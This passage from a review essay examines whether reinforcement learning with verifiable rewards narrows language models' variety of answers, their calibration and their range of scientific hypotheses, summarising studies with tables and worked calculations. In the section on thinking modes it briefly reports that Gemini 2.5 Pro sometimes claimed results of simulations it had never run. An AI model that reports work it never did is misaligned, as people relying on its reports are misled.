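Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems that every version of the smaller model had solved at least 16 times. These problems are relatively easy for the models, and losing an alternative approach to an easy problem does little harm unless a harder problem requires that approach.

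### Which stage of training removes the variety

RLVR is only one stage in the training of most released models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of training that began from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage.

The Think line first learns to imitate long written reasoning by two other models, then goes through preference training and RLVR. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after its imitation stage. It trains on examples from a wider range of sources, without the written reasoning, and then also goes through preference training and RLVR. The RL-Zero line applies RLVR directly to the base model.

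Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task, removed any written reasoning, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning using embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%:

| Line | Imitation | Preference training | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
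| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In these models, most of the loss of variety came before RLVR, so comparing only the base and finished models would overstate RLVR's effect. The size of the loss also varied with the training data. Imitating two similar models removed far more variety than learning from many sources, and training the narrowed Think model on the broader examples restored some of the variety it had lost.

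The small changes in the RLVR column don't show that RLVR is harmless. The RL-Zero models kept their variety, but they also improved little. On school-level maths problems, they got 50 to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that hardly changes a model's accuracy may hardly change its variety either. On the same problems, RLVR had more effect in the Instruct line, where that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

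The embedding measure is also among those that Lee and colleagues found unreliable for telling approaches apart, and Karouzos and colleagues applied it only to the answers, not the reasoning. A model's final answers could stay equally varied while its reasoning settled on one method, or its answers could become less varied while its reasoning did not. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that the Think line imitated, had been trained with RLVR, so RLVR may have indirectly caused part of the loss in the imitation column.

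Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On the maths tasks, 57 to 64% of the decline remained, so over a third of it came from removing errors. On one programming test, less than 10% remained.

Zhou and Li tested whether a model can become accurate without narrowing so much. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model by imitation on several correct solutions to each Countdown puzzle. On new puzzles it reached a pass@1 of 33.3% and a coverage of 70.9%, while the GRPO-trained model had a pass@1 of 42.9% and a coverage of 26.8%. Coverage rose from 47.1% when the training data had one solution per puzzle to 76.6% when it had eight. The comparison is uneven because a program supplied the imitation-trained model with the variety that the test measured. The result shows that a small model can produce many different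 solutions and still be fairly accurate, but most real problems don't come with a list of correct solutions to learn from.

They also measured the Olmo 3 models on the six sets of maths problems. The RLVR stage raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the spread of first calculations fell by only about 10%. The earlier stages may have preserved this variety by giving the model many usable approaches before RLVR began, but comparing finished models cannot separate this effect from differences in data, training length and settings.

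### How the loss spreads to unsolved problems

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If training on one problem affected only the answers to that problem, a model would therefore keep exploring an unsolved problem much as its starting version did. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* by treating the training run as a search. They compared all the answers a model wrote to each training problem during the run with the same number of answers from the starting model.

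At first, the model in training solved new problems faster than the starting model. Later it slowed down, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems in the same number of attempts. This happened with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on both easier and harder problem sets.

The model in training also gave fewer different final answers to the problems it had not solved. Song and colleagues conclude that once a model narrows its range of answers to solved problems, the narrowing carries over to unsolved ones.

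The trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model, so some of the answers it stopped giving must have been correct. If it had only learned to avoid hopeless guesses, it should have solved at least as many. It also gave fewer different answers to the problems it left unsolved, but this comparison is inexact because the two models left different problems unsolved, and these may differ in how many plausible answers they have.

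In the earlier example, a model stopped trying route B because route A succeeded more often on the same problem. Song and colleagues' result suggests that a model can also stop trying an answer because of what succeeded on other problems, without any evidence about the problem in question. However, all their problems had answer keys, and a final answer to a maths problem is much simpler than a scientific hypothesis.

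### From small models to the largest

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models are thought to have. There is no clear trend across the sizes tested. The spread of first calculations fell more in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, and Yue and colleagues still found a gap at 32 billion. But in Lee and colleagues' study, the number of approaches fell by 22% at 3 billion parameters and by only 10% at 7 billion.

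Training might narrow a larger model either less or more than a smaller one. A larger model starts with more routes that it can finish, so more of them should appear among its sampled answers and earn rewards. But it also solves more of its training problems from the start, and Yuan and colleagues argue that training on solved problems is what narrows a model. Developers can avoid some of this narrowing by choosing harder problems.

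How a model is trained may matter more than its size. Many of these experiments train on the same few thousand maths problems many times, whereas developers of the largest models train on many kinds of task and combine RLVR with other methods. The Olmo 3 results show that even a model of 7 billion parameters can lose little at the RLVR stage. The small-model experiments are therefore good evidence that RLVR can make a model stop trying routes it could finish, but they are a poor guide to how much any particular large model has lost.

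To find out whether RLVR makes a large model try fewer approaches, researchers would need copies of the model from just before and just after that training stage, which companies with closed models rarely release. They would also need to count the different approaches the model tries instead of the problems it solves, because a model that solves nearly every problem in a test can keep a high pass@k while trying fewer approaches.

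## Whether the narrowing reaches judgement on open questions

The third premise of the worry about science is that the concentration extends from solutions of checkable problems to hypotheses on open questions. Song and colleagues found that a model in training also tried fewer answers to problems it had not solved. This is some evidence for the premise, but careful reasoning could have settled every one of those problems. On an open question, the evidence may give one hypothesis a 70% chance and another 30%, and further reasoning won't remove the doubt. RLVR could then do harm in two ways, by making a model stop naming the less likely hypothesis or by making it stop giving that hypothesis a fair probability.

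### Why the reward favours a single answer

Suppose a model is asked many questions of one type, such as whether a drug that shrinks tumours in mice will fail in patients. Answer A ("it will fail") is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model has no information beforehand that distinguishes one question from another. If it gives answer A with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. A model that answers B 30% of the time, as often as B is right, averages 0.58, while one that always answers A averages 0.70.

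In the earlier example of two correct routes, both earned the same reward, and A's lead grew only because of how the training steps worked. Here the reward is highest when B disappears. A training rule that preserved the proportions of equally rewarded answers would not stop B from disappearing, because B earns less reward than A.

A model that stops naming B could still say, when asked, that B has a 30% chance. The right-or-wrong reward does not depend on that reply, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as indifferent to the model's confidence. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect that a model will stop naming B unprompted, but no definite prediction about how likely the model thinks B is.

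### A reward that includes confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states how confident it is in its answer. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. In the 70/30 case, the rewards are:

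| Answer and stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| A, 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| A, 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| B, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is to give the most probable answer and state its true probability. They also show why the Brier score works and some other scores would not. A logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the penalty for a confident mistake can outweigh any gain from being right. If the reward used a logarithmic score and a model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn an average of −0.19, while giving an answer it knew to be wrong, with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

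RLCR thus rewards the model for reporting its 30% doubt, but it still rewards naming A every time. A reader can infer that the other 30% belongs to B when there are only two possible answers. But if a model replies "infection, 70%" about a disease with twenty possible causes, the reader can't tell which other causes make up the remaining 30%.

### Stated confidence before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with each of the two rewards. They also told the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

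| Model | Accuracy on training task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's calibration error equals its error rate in both cases, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The base model's figures imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, so it was already badly overconfident, and RLVR removed the little doubt it expressed. Calibration error still fell on the training task, because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, but it grew on the other tests, where accuracy barely changed. In models trained on maths, RLVR likewise lowered the error from 0.39 to 0.26 on maths and raised it from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

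Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidence the model gave to mutually exclusive answers. Outside the training task, the totals exceeded 100% for both trained models, though by less for RLCR. So a model that gives near certainty to answer A may give the same to answer B if it produces B in another sample. A scientist who reads only one sample can't tell whether the model's confidence has become uninformative or the model has moved from the minority answer to the majority one.

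Prompting reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty, the error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during a GRPO run. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on a 2024 competition, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary calibration error can shrink just because accuracy improves, so they measured overconfidence using only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

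When Ma and colleagues don't ask a model for its confidence, they measure it by the probability the model assigns to its own text. If that probability is what rose here, the result partly restates the second premise, because a model with more concentrated outputs assigns each of them a higher probability. The result would then be weaker evidence about judgement than the stated confidences in the RLCR experiments.

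They also offer a proof that the best policy under a right-or-wrong reward puts all its probability on one answer. But Lochab and colleagues showed that any mix of correct answers earns the same reward as one correct answer, so a single answer is strictly best only in cases like the 70/30 one.

Ma and colleagues dispute that RLCR avoids a loss of accuracy. It lost less than one percentage point on Damani and colleagues' training tasks, but it was noticeably less accurate than GRPO on the 2024 competition. Ma and colleagues' alternative, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, matched GRPO's accuracy over five maths tests and beat RLCR's by 4.3%.

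Even a calibrated model may express its doubts coarsely. Fan and colleagues found that models' stated confidences fell on a handful of values, so right and wrong answers often had the same stated confidence. They found this in models trained with GRPO, RLCR and Ma and colleagues' method, but also in an untrained base model, so RLVR did not create the problem. A model that reports only a few round numbers can't distinguish a rival hypothesis with a 2% chance, which may be worth a quick test, from one with a 0.1% chance.

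### Training on uncertain outcomes

Developers could avoid the 70/30 problem by asking for a probability and scoring it against the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) did this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and found that GRPO still drove the forecasts to extremes.

The cause is the step described earlier, in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose an experiment has a 70% chance of success and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 80%. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The 80% forecast scores 0.13 more than the 70% forecast after a success and 0.41 less after a failure. Its average reward is lower, because 0.7 × 0.13 is less than 0.3 × 0.41, so training should favour the honest forecast of 70%.

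Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. In a group of two, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 80% forecast now wins in 70% of cases and loses by the same margin in the other 30%, so training favours it. For the same reason, training favours 90% over 80%, and 99% over 90%. Because the size of each loss no longer counts, the more common outcome determines which way training moves the forecast.

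In a simulation with 20 types of question, GRPO training pushed forecasts to 1% when the true rate was below one half and to 99% when it was above, the lowest and highest values allowed. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on laboratory data to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a given trait in cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO, but 0.04 or less when they left out the division or used either of two other training methods, one of them PPO. Accuracy was almost identical in all four cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the poor calibration.

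This is the clearest case of training lowering a reasonable 30% probability to almost zero on a real scientific question. The effect is easy to avoid because it depends on one step of one algorithm. The case doesn't show that ordinary RLVR, which never scores a stated probability, has the same effect on a model's credences.

### Predicting how people disagree

A different test is whether a model recognises that people disagree on a question. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) used items that several people had labelled, such as posts judged for hatefulness and pairs of chatbot replies compared for helpfulness. Models had to estimate the share of people who would choose a given label. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in the same series with preference-trained models built on the same base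 models.

The R1 models gave the better estimate in only 18% of matched comparisons on items where between a third and a half of the people disagreed with the majority. On randomly chosen items, which include many that people agree about, they gave the better estimate in 62%.

Reasoning alone does not explain the poor result on divisive items. With no worked examples in the prompt, the preference-trained models' estimates differed from the true share by an average of about 26 percentage points across the five datasets when they answered directly, and 21 when they reasoned step by step first. The R1 models, which always reason at length, were off by about 25. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which R1 and its preference-trained counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the labelling instructions, as though everyone would apply them in the same way,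 while the other model's response took people's different backgrounds into account.

These results fit the third premise, but they don't isolate the effect of RLVR. Only the largest model in the R1 series went through RLVR, while the smaller ones learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. Predicting disagreement is also different from being uncertain, and Ni and colleagues treat the two as separate abilities. A model could be rightly sure that vaccines do not cause autism and still accurately estimate how many people believe they do.

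### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that can be used on open questions even when there is no outcome to check and no survey to compare with. It relies on the Bayesian principle that reasoners should not be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move.

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 70% chance and plans a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A positive result has a 68% chance and would raise her belief to about 82%. A negative result has a 32% chance and would lower it to about 44%. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly 70%. If she expected the test to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

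To apply this, He and colleagues record a model's belief early and late in its reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line to the results:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief

The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁. It should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner, apart from chance variation. A positive score indicates belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% rises by 6 percentage points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 20%.

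The questions came from forecasting sites, from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. A second model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. These are the scores for step-by-step reasoning without special instructions:

| Model | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
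|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score except GPT-4o's on forecasts differed significantly from zero. Telling models to think critically only lowered the average score across all setups from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, no score on forecasts differed significantly from zero. On paper decisions, 11 of 18 scores still did, and some were above 0.2. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions.

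R1 was the only reasoning model of the six, and it scored lower than V3, its closest relative, in all three areas. If RLVR entrenched beliefs, R1 would more likely have scored higher. But the scores are per step of reasoning, and R1 writes long chains, so a smaller effect at each step could add up to as much or more in total. He and colleagues also say they did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

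Rating beliefs from text adds another doubt. A model might begin with cautious phrases and state its view plainly only at the end. GPT-4o's ratings would then move away from the middle even though the model's view had never changed. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1's text sometimes continued as though the answer were undecided when the answer could already be predicted from the model's internal activity.

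### Hypotheses for recent research

The largest study of what models propose on real scientific questions found more variety among reasoning models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. They used a model to extract each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses, and removed passages that gave the hypotheses away. They then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, and two were research agents, at least one of which could search the web.

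They compared the hypotheses using embeddings. For the same paper, non-reasoning models produced hypotheses that were more alike than those of any other group. Hypotheses from reasoning models differed more from one another, from those of non-reasoning models and from the authors' own. They also spread over a wider range relative to each paper's background, and model size alone did not explain the difference. The data were inconclusive on whether people's hypotheses or those of reasoning models ranged more widely.

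This is the best evidence against the third premise, since a simple version of the premise implies that reasoning models would propose a narrower range. But the study did not measure how many different hypotheses one model gives when asked the same question many times, which RLVR should affect most directly. Embeddings can also differ because of wording rather than ideas, as Lee and colleagues found for solutions to maths problems.

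Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Human authors proposed them infrequently, and all the models, including the research agents, proposed them even less often. Null hypotheses are not always minority views, but papers seldom state them, so counting them shows whether a model will propose something rare in its training text. Bao and colleagues think the models' shortage reflects a literature in which scientists leave failed studies unpublished. That explanation does not involve RLVR, and the shortage in non-reasoning models supports it. The comparison with people may be slightly unfair, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have worded them after seeing their results.

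Bao and colleagues sent each author five dissimilar hypotheses about their own paper. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even among ideas they rated equally good. Each extra point of rated probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to adopt an idea, compared with 0.12 for each extra point of novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the models' ideas, though they did not rate them lower in quality. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

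These preferences would matter if developers extended reinforcement learning to open questions by rewarding hypotheses that experts like. Rewarding ideas that experts are willing to adopt would favour familiar and probable ideas over unusual ones. Using a model as the judge would add noise, since no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and the models rarely gave very high or very low scores. Bao and colleagues did better by training a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the idea that a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs. By comparison, human peer reviewers of conference papers agree with each other in about 61% of comparable pairs.

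Bao and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, about three quarters of abstracts contained no null claim. That share had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI use is more common. The range of topics in medicine first widened and then contracted. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but much else changed in research after 2022. RLVR cannot have started the rise, which began nearly two years before o1 was released.

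Bao and colleagues also simulated a field in which AI lets researchers run more studies but gives those studies shared errors and suppresses null results. On a scale where 1 means no error, the field's knowledge reached 0.47 with suppression and 0.76 without it. The best level of AI use was between none and full automation, and it was lower in fields that already had many studies. The shared errors and suppression are assumptions of the simulation, so the results illustrate how these harms could combine but are not evidence that they occur.

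### Thinking switched on and off

Some models can answer either directly or after extended reasoning, usually called thinking, so the two modes can be compared with the training held fixed. In *Failing to Falsify*, described earlier, Qwen3-32B solved more of the number games when it reasoned first, but tried less often to disprove its guesses. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested the same model on evidence supplied by someone else.

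Their puzzles use invented words so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge. A puzzle might state that members of a made-up group normally have some property and that one individual is a member. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model must answer whether the individual still has the property. Some facts support the model's current answer, and others, such as an exception to the rule, should overturn it. The bias gap is the model's accuracy on the supporting facts minus its accuracy on the overturning ones.

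On puzzles about rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B had a bias gap of 0.67 when it answered directly and 0.01 when it thought first. On puzzles about nested categories, thinking reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.07. Thinking can make a model much more likely to give up a belief when it is given contrary evidence, even if it does not make the model look for such evidence.

In other models, thinking did not consistently go with less bias. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.67 on the puzzles about exceptions and none on the nested categories. When a fact should have overturned its answer, it described the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time but changed its answer correctly only 20% of the time. Gemma-4-12B had a gap of 0.08 without extended thinking. Some small gaps also depended on the wording of the test. Another Gemma model's gap rose from about zero to 0.26 when Sadhu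 and colleagues reversed the order of two questions.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models update their beliefs by the right amount. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model received a prior probability for each class, the rules that determined how likely each result was, and the results so far, then had to give new probabilities. Without thinking, models gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With thinking, three recent open models came close to the exact probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and the best of them matched the Bayesian reasoner throughout.

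In harder worlds, no formula gave the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run. When it could run code, its probabilities were close to the correct ones.

A reasoning model can therefore update on evidence very well, which counts against the idea that training on checkable answers destroys this ability. But the task supplied the hypotheses, the priors and the probability of each result, so finding the new probabilities was a maths problem with a checkable answer, which RLVR should make models good at. The test did not cover thinking of the hypotheses or judging how well each explains the data, both of which a scientist has to do on a real open question. It also did not cover using evidence during a long research task, where agents often ignore what they find.

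In Filbry and colleagues' other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, the model chose its own candidates and judged how well each fitted the answers. Here too, thinking helped all three models, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. Consistency is a weaker standard, because a model can be consistent and still never consider the right animal.

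### Separating RLVR from everything else

Reasoning models have usually gone through RLVR, but they also generate more reasoning before answering, and may have been trained on different examples and had different preference training. In Bao and colleagues' study, four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI and the fifth was DeepSeek R1, while the other group included several much smaller models. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the range of hypotheses.

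Comparing the same model with thinking on and off removes most of these differences, but it does not test the effect of RLVR, because the model has the same training in both modes. The RLCR experiments compare models with different training, but RLCR changed both the reward and the prompt, which included an instruction to reason about uncertainty. These experiments also measured confidence only on questions with known answers. None of these studies compares the same model before and after RLVR on open scientific questions.

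An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose researchers ask a model the same open question 100 times and count the different hypotheses it names:

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 6 | 10 |
| After RLVR | 3 | 7 |

RLVR removes three hypotheses in either mode, and thinking adds four. Someone who compared an ordinary chat model (6) with a finished reasoning model (7) would correctly conclude that reasoning models consider a wider range of hypotheses, even though RLVR had narrowed that range. The wider range that Bao and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the third premise, although it suggests that any narrowing is smaller than the benefit of whatever else differs between the two groups.

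Researchers could fill in such a table with real numbers, because the developers of Olmo 3 released copies of the models from before and after the RLVR stage. Karouzos and colleagues already tested the thinking models with thinking suppressed, by supplying an empty block of reasoning so that the model went straight to its answer. But a model trained to think may perform oddly without thinking, so the comparison before and after RLVR matters most with thinking on.

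The Olmo 3 family also allows a direct test of whether narrowing spreads from one subject to another. Its developers used RLVR to train four separate versions of the base model, one each for mathematics, programming, following instructions, and a general mixture. They trained later versions of the mathematics and programming models for more steps. If the mathematics model named fewer possible causes of a disease than the base model, and the longer-trained version named fewer still, that would be strong evidence for the third premise. But base models follow instructions poorly, so researchers would have to make sure that badly formatted replies didn't distort the count of hypotheses.

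Questions that were open when a model's training text ended, but that scientists have since settled, can show whether the model was right to stop naming certain hypotheses. For each question, researchers would sample many answers and count the hypotheses that differ in content. They would also ask the model for the probability of each rival by name, then present evidence for one rival and compare the change in the probability it assigns with what Bayes' rule requires. Counting alone would not be enough, because a model might name fewer hypotheses and still judge a rival fairly when someone else brings it up.

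## Whether different models converge on the same hypotheses

The fourth premise of the worry about science is that different models concentrate on the same hypotheses. If they concentrated on different ones, the field could still consider many hypotheses even if each model considered few. Ten models that each focused on a different hypothesis would together cover all ten.

Such models resemble the stubborn doctors in Zollman's simulations, whose persistence kept the group from agreeing too early. The feared harm would occur only if the models favoured the same hypotheses and so missed the same ones.

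### Counting independent opinions

A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of asking more models. Suppose n models make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent answers would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for votes by adding up variances. The variance of an average of n opinions has one term for each opinion and one for each ordered pair of opinions. The pair terms are zero if the errors are independent, so the average has 1/n of the variance of a single opinion. If the errors have correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

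Ten models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.8 independent models (10/5.5). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so adding more models barely helps.

| Correlation | 10 models count as | 100 models count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
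| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between any two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for questions with extremely large or small answers. By the formula, the 15 models are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so choosing models from different companies would not have helped much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families served as judges and were equivalent to about two independent ones.

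The correlation used in the formula should be between the models' errors rather than their answers, because models that are all correct also agree. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models, which would make them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Some of that agreement presumably came from all five being right, so 1.6 is probably too low.

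The formula also doesn't measure how many different hypotheses the models produce. If ten models each give the leading hypothesis 90% of the time and otherwise give a rival that no other model gives, they will usually all be wrong when the leading hypothesis is false. But someone who samples all ten often enough will get eleven hypotheses. The correlation of errors matters to a researcher deciding which hypothesis to believe, but the number of different hypotheses is more important when looking for ideas to test.

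### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the team used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

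The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from a single model.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than first appeared. If the 25 models had been indistinguishable, the 50 most similar answers would have come from about 22 of them, rather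 than eight.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, a method that doesn't use embeddings. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. Most answers therefore made the same comparison, but the original answers also contained 144 different comparisons, including time as a thief.

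Neither team knows how often people would choose a river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of their participants' answers came from language models.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content and form. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. But newer models repeated themselves more, with differences between a model's own answers shrinking on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

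This is only partly reassuring for science, because many of the 25 measures concern form, such as headings and opening phrases, and the models' answers became more similar in overall meaning. Qiu and colleagues also scored the similarity between current models on a scale where 0 means their answers are as different as two random ones and 1 means they are as alike as two from the same model. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning and 0.12 for opening phrases. They scored 0.81 on a measure that matched answers sentence by sentence, which followed people's ratings of meaning more closely than the overall measure did. Models may therefore share a general idea but differ in its details, and the details of a scientific hypothesis can determine which experiment would test it.

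### Hypotheses that extend a scientific paper

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model proposed a new hypothesis to extend each paper, ten separate times.

They estimated the number of different hypotheses in a set with the Vendi score, which is 1 for ten identical texts and 10 for ten with no similarity to one another. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the texts' similarity matrix divided by the number of texts. For two texts with similarity s, these eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two texts with a similarity of 0.72 therefore have a score of 1.50, and two with a similarity of 0.64 have a score of 1.60.

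| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Average similarity, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number, ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number, one hypothesis from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Effective number, ten hypotheses about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of hypotheses by about a quarter in materials science and a fifth in biology. The gain appeared for every paper, but it was small.

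The last row gives a sense of scale, but it sets too high a standard because ten ideas for extending one paper must share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same embedding model as Bisht and colleagues, found that answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The hypotheses from different companies' models in Bisht and colleagues' study were slightly less similar than that. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different requests, but it means that a similarity of 0.64 cannot show that two models proposed the same hypothesis. Readers would have to judge whether the hypotheses made the same prediction, much as Lee and colleagues sorted mathematical solutions by approach.

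The instructions may also have made the models' hypotheses more similar. Each model had to propose a single hypothesis based on a gap or open question identified in the paper. If a paper names two open questions, human experts given the same instructions might also cluster around them, but Bisht and colleagues did not ask any. Asking for one hypothesis also shows only each model's first choice, so the result is little evidence of what the models would propose if asked for ten.

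### Where a shared favourite comes from

These studies do not attribute the convergence to RLVR. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and text written by other models as possibilities. Bisht and colleagues mainly blame preference training, which rewards answers that people find familiar. They also mention the shared scientific literature and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and cite an experiment in which a model picked up another model's tendency only from number sequences the other had written. But they say only that their results are consistent with preference training narrowing the models, because they tested finished models and did not compare stages of training.

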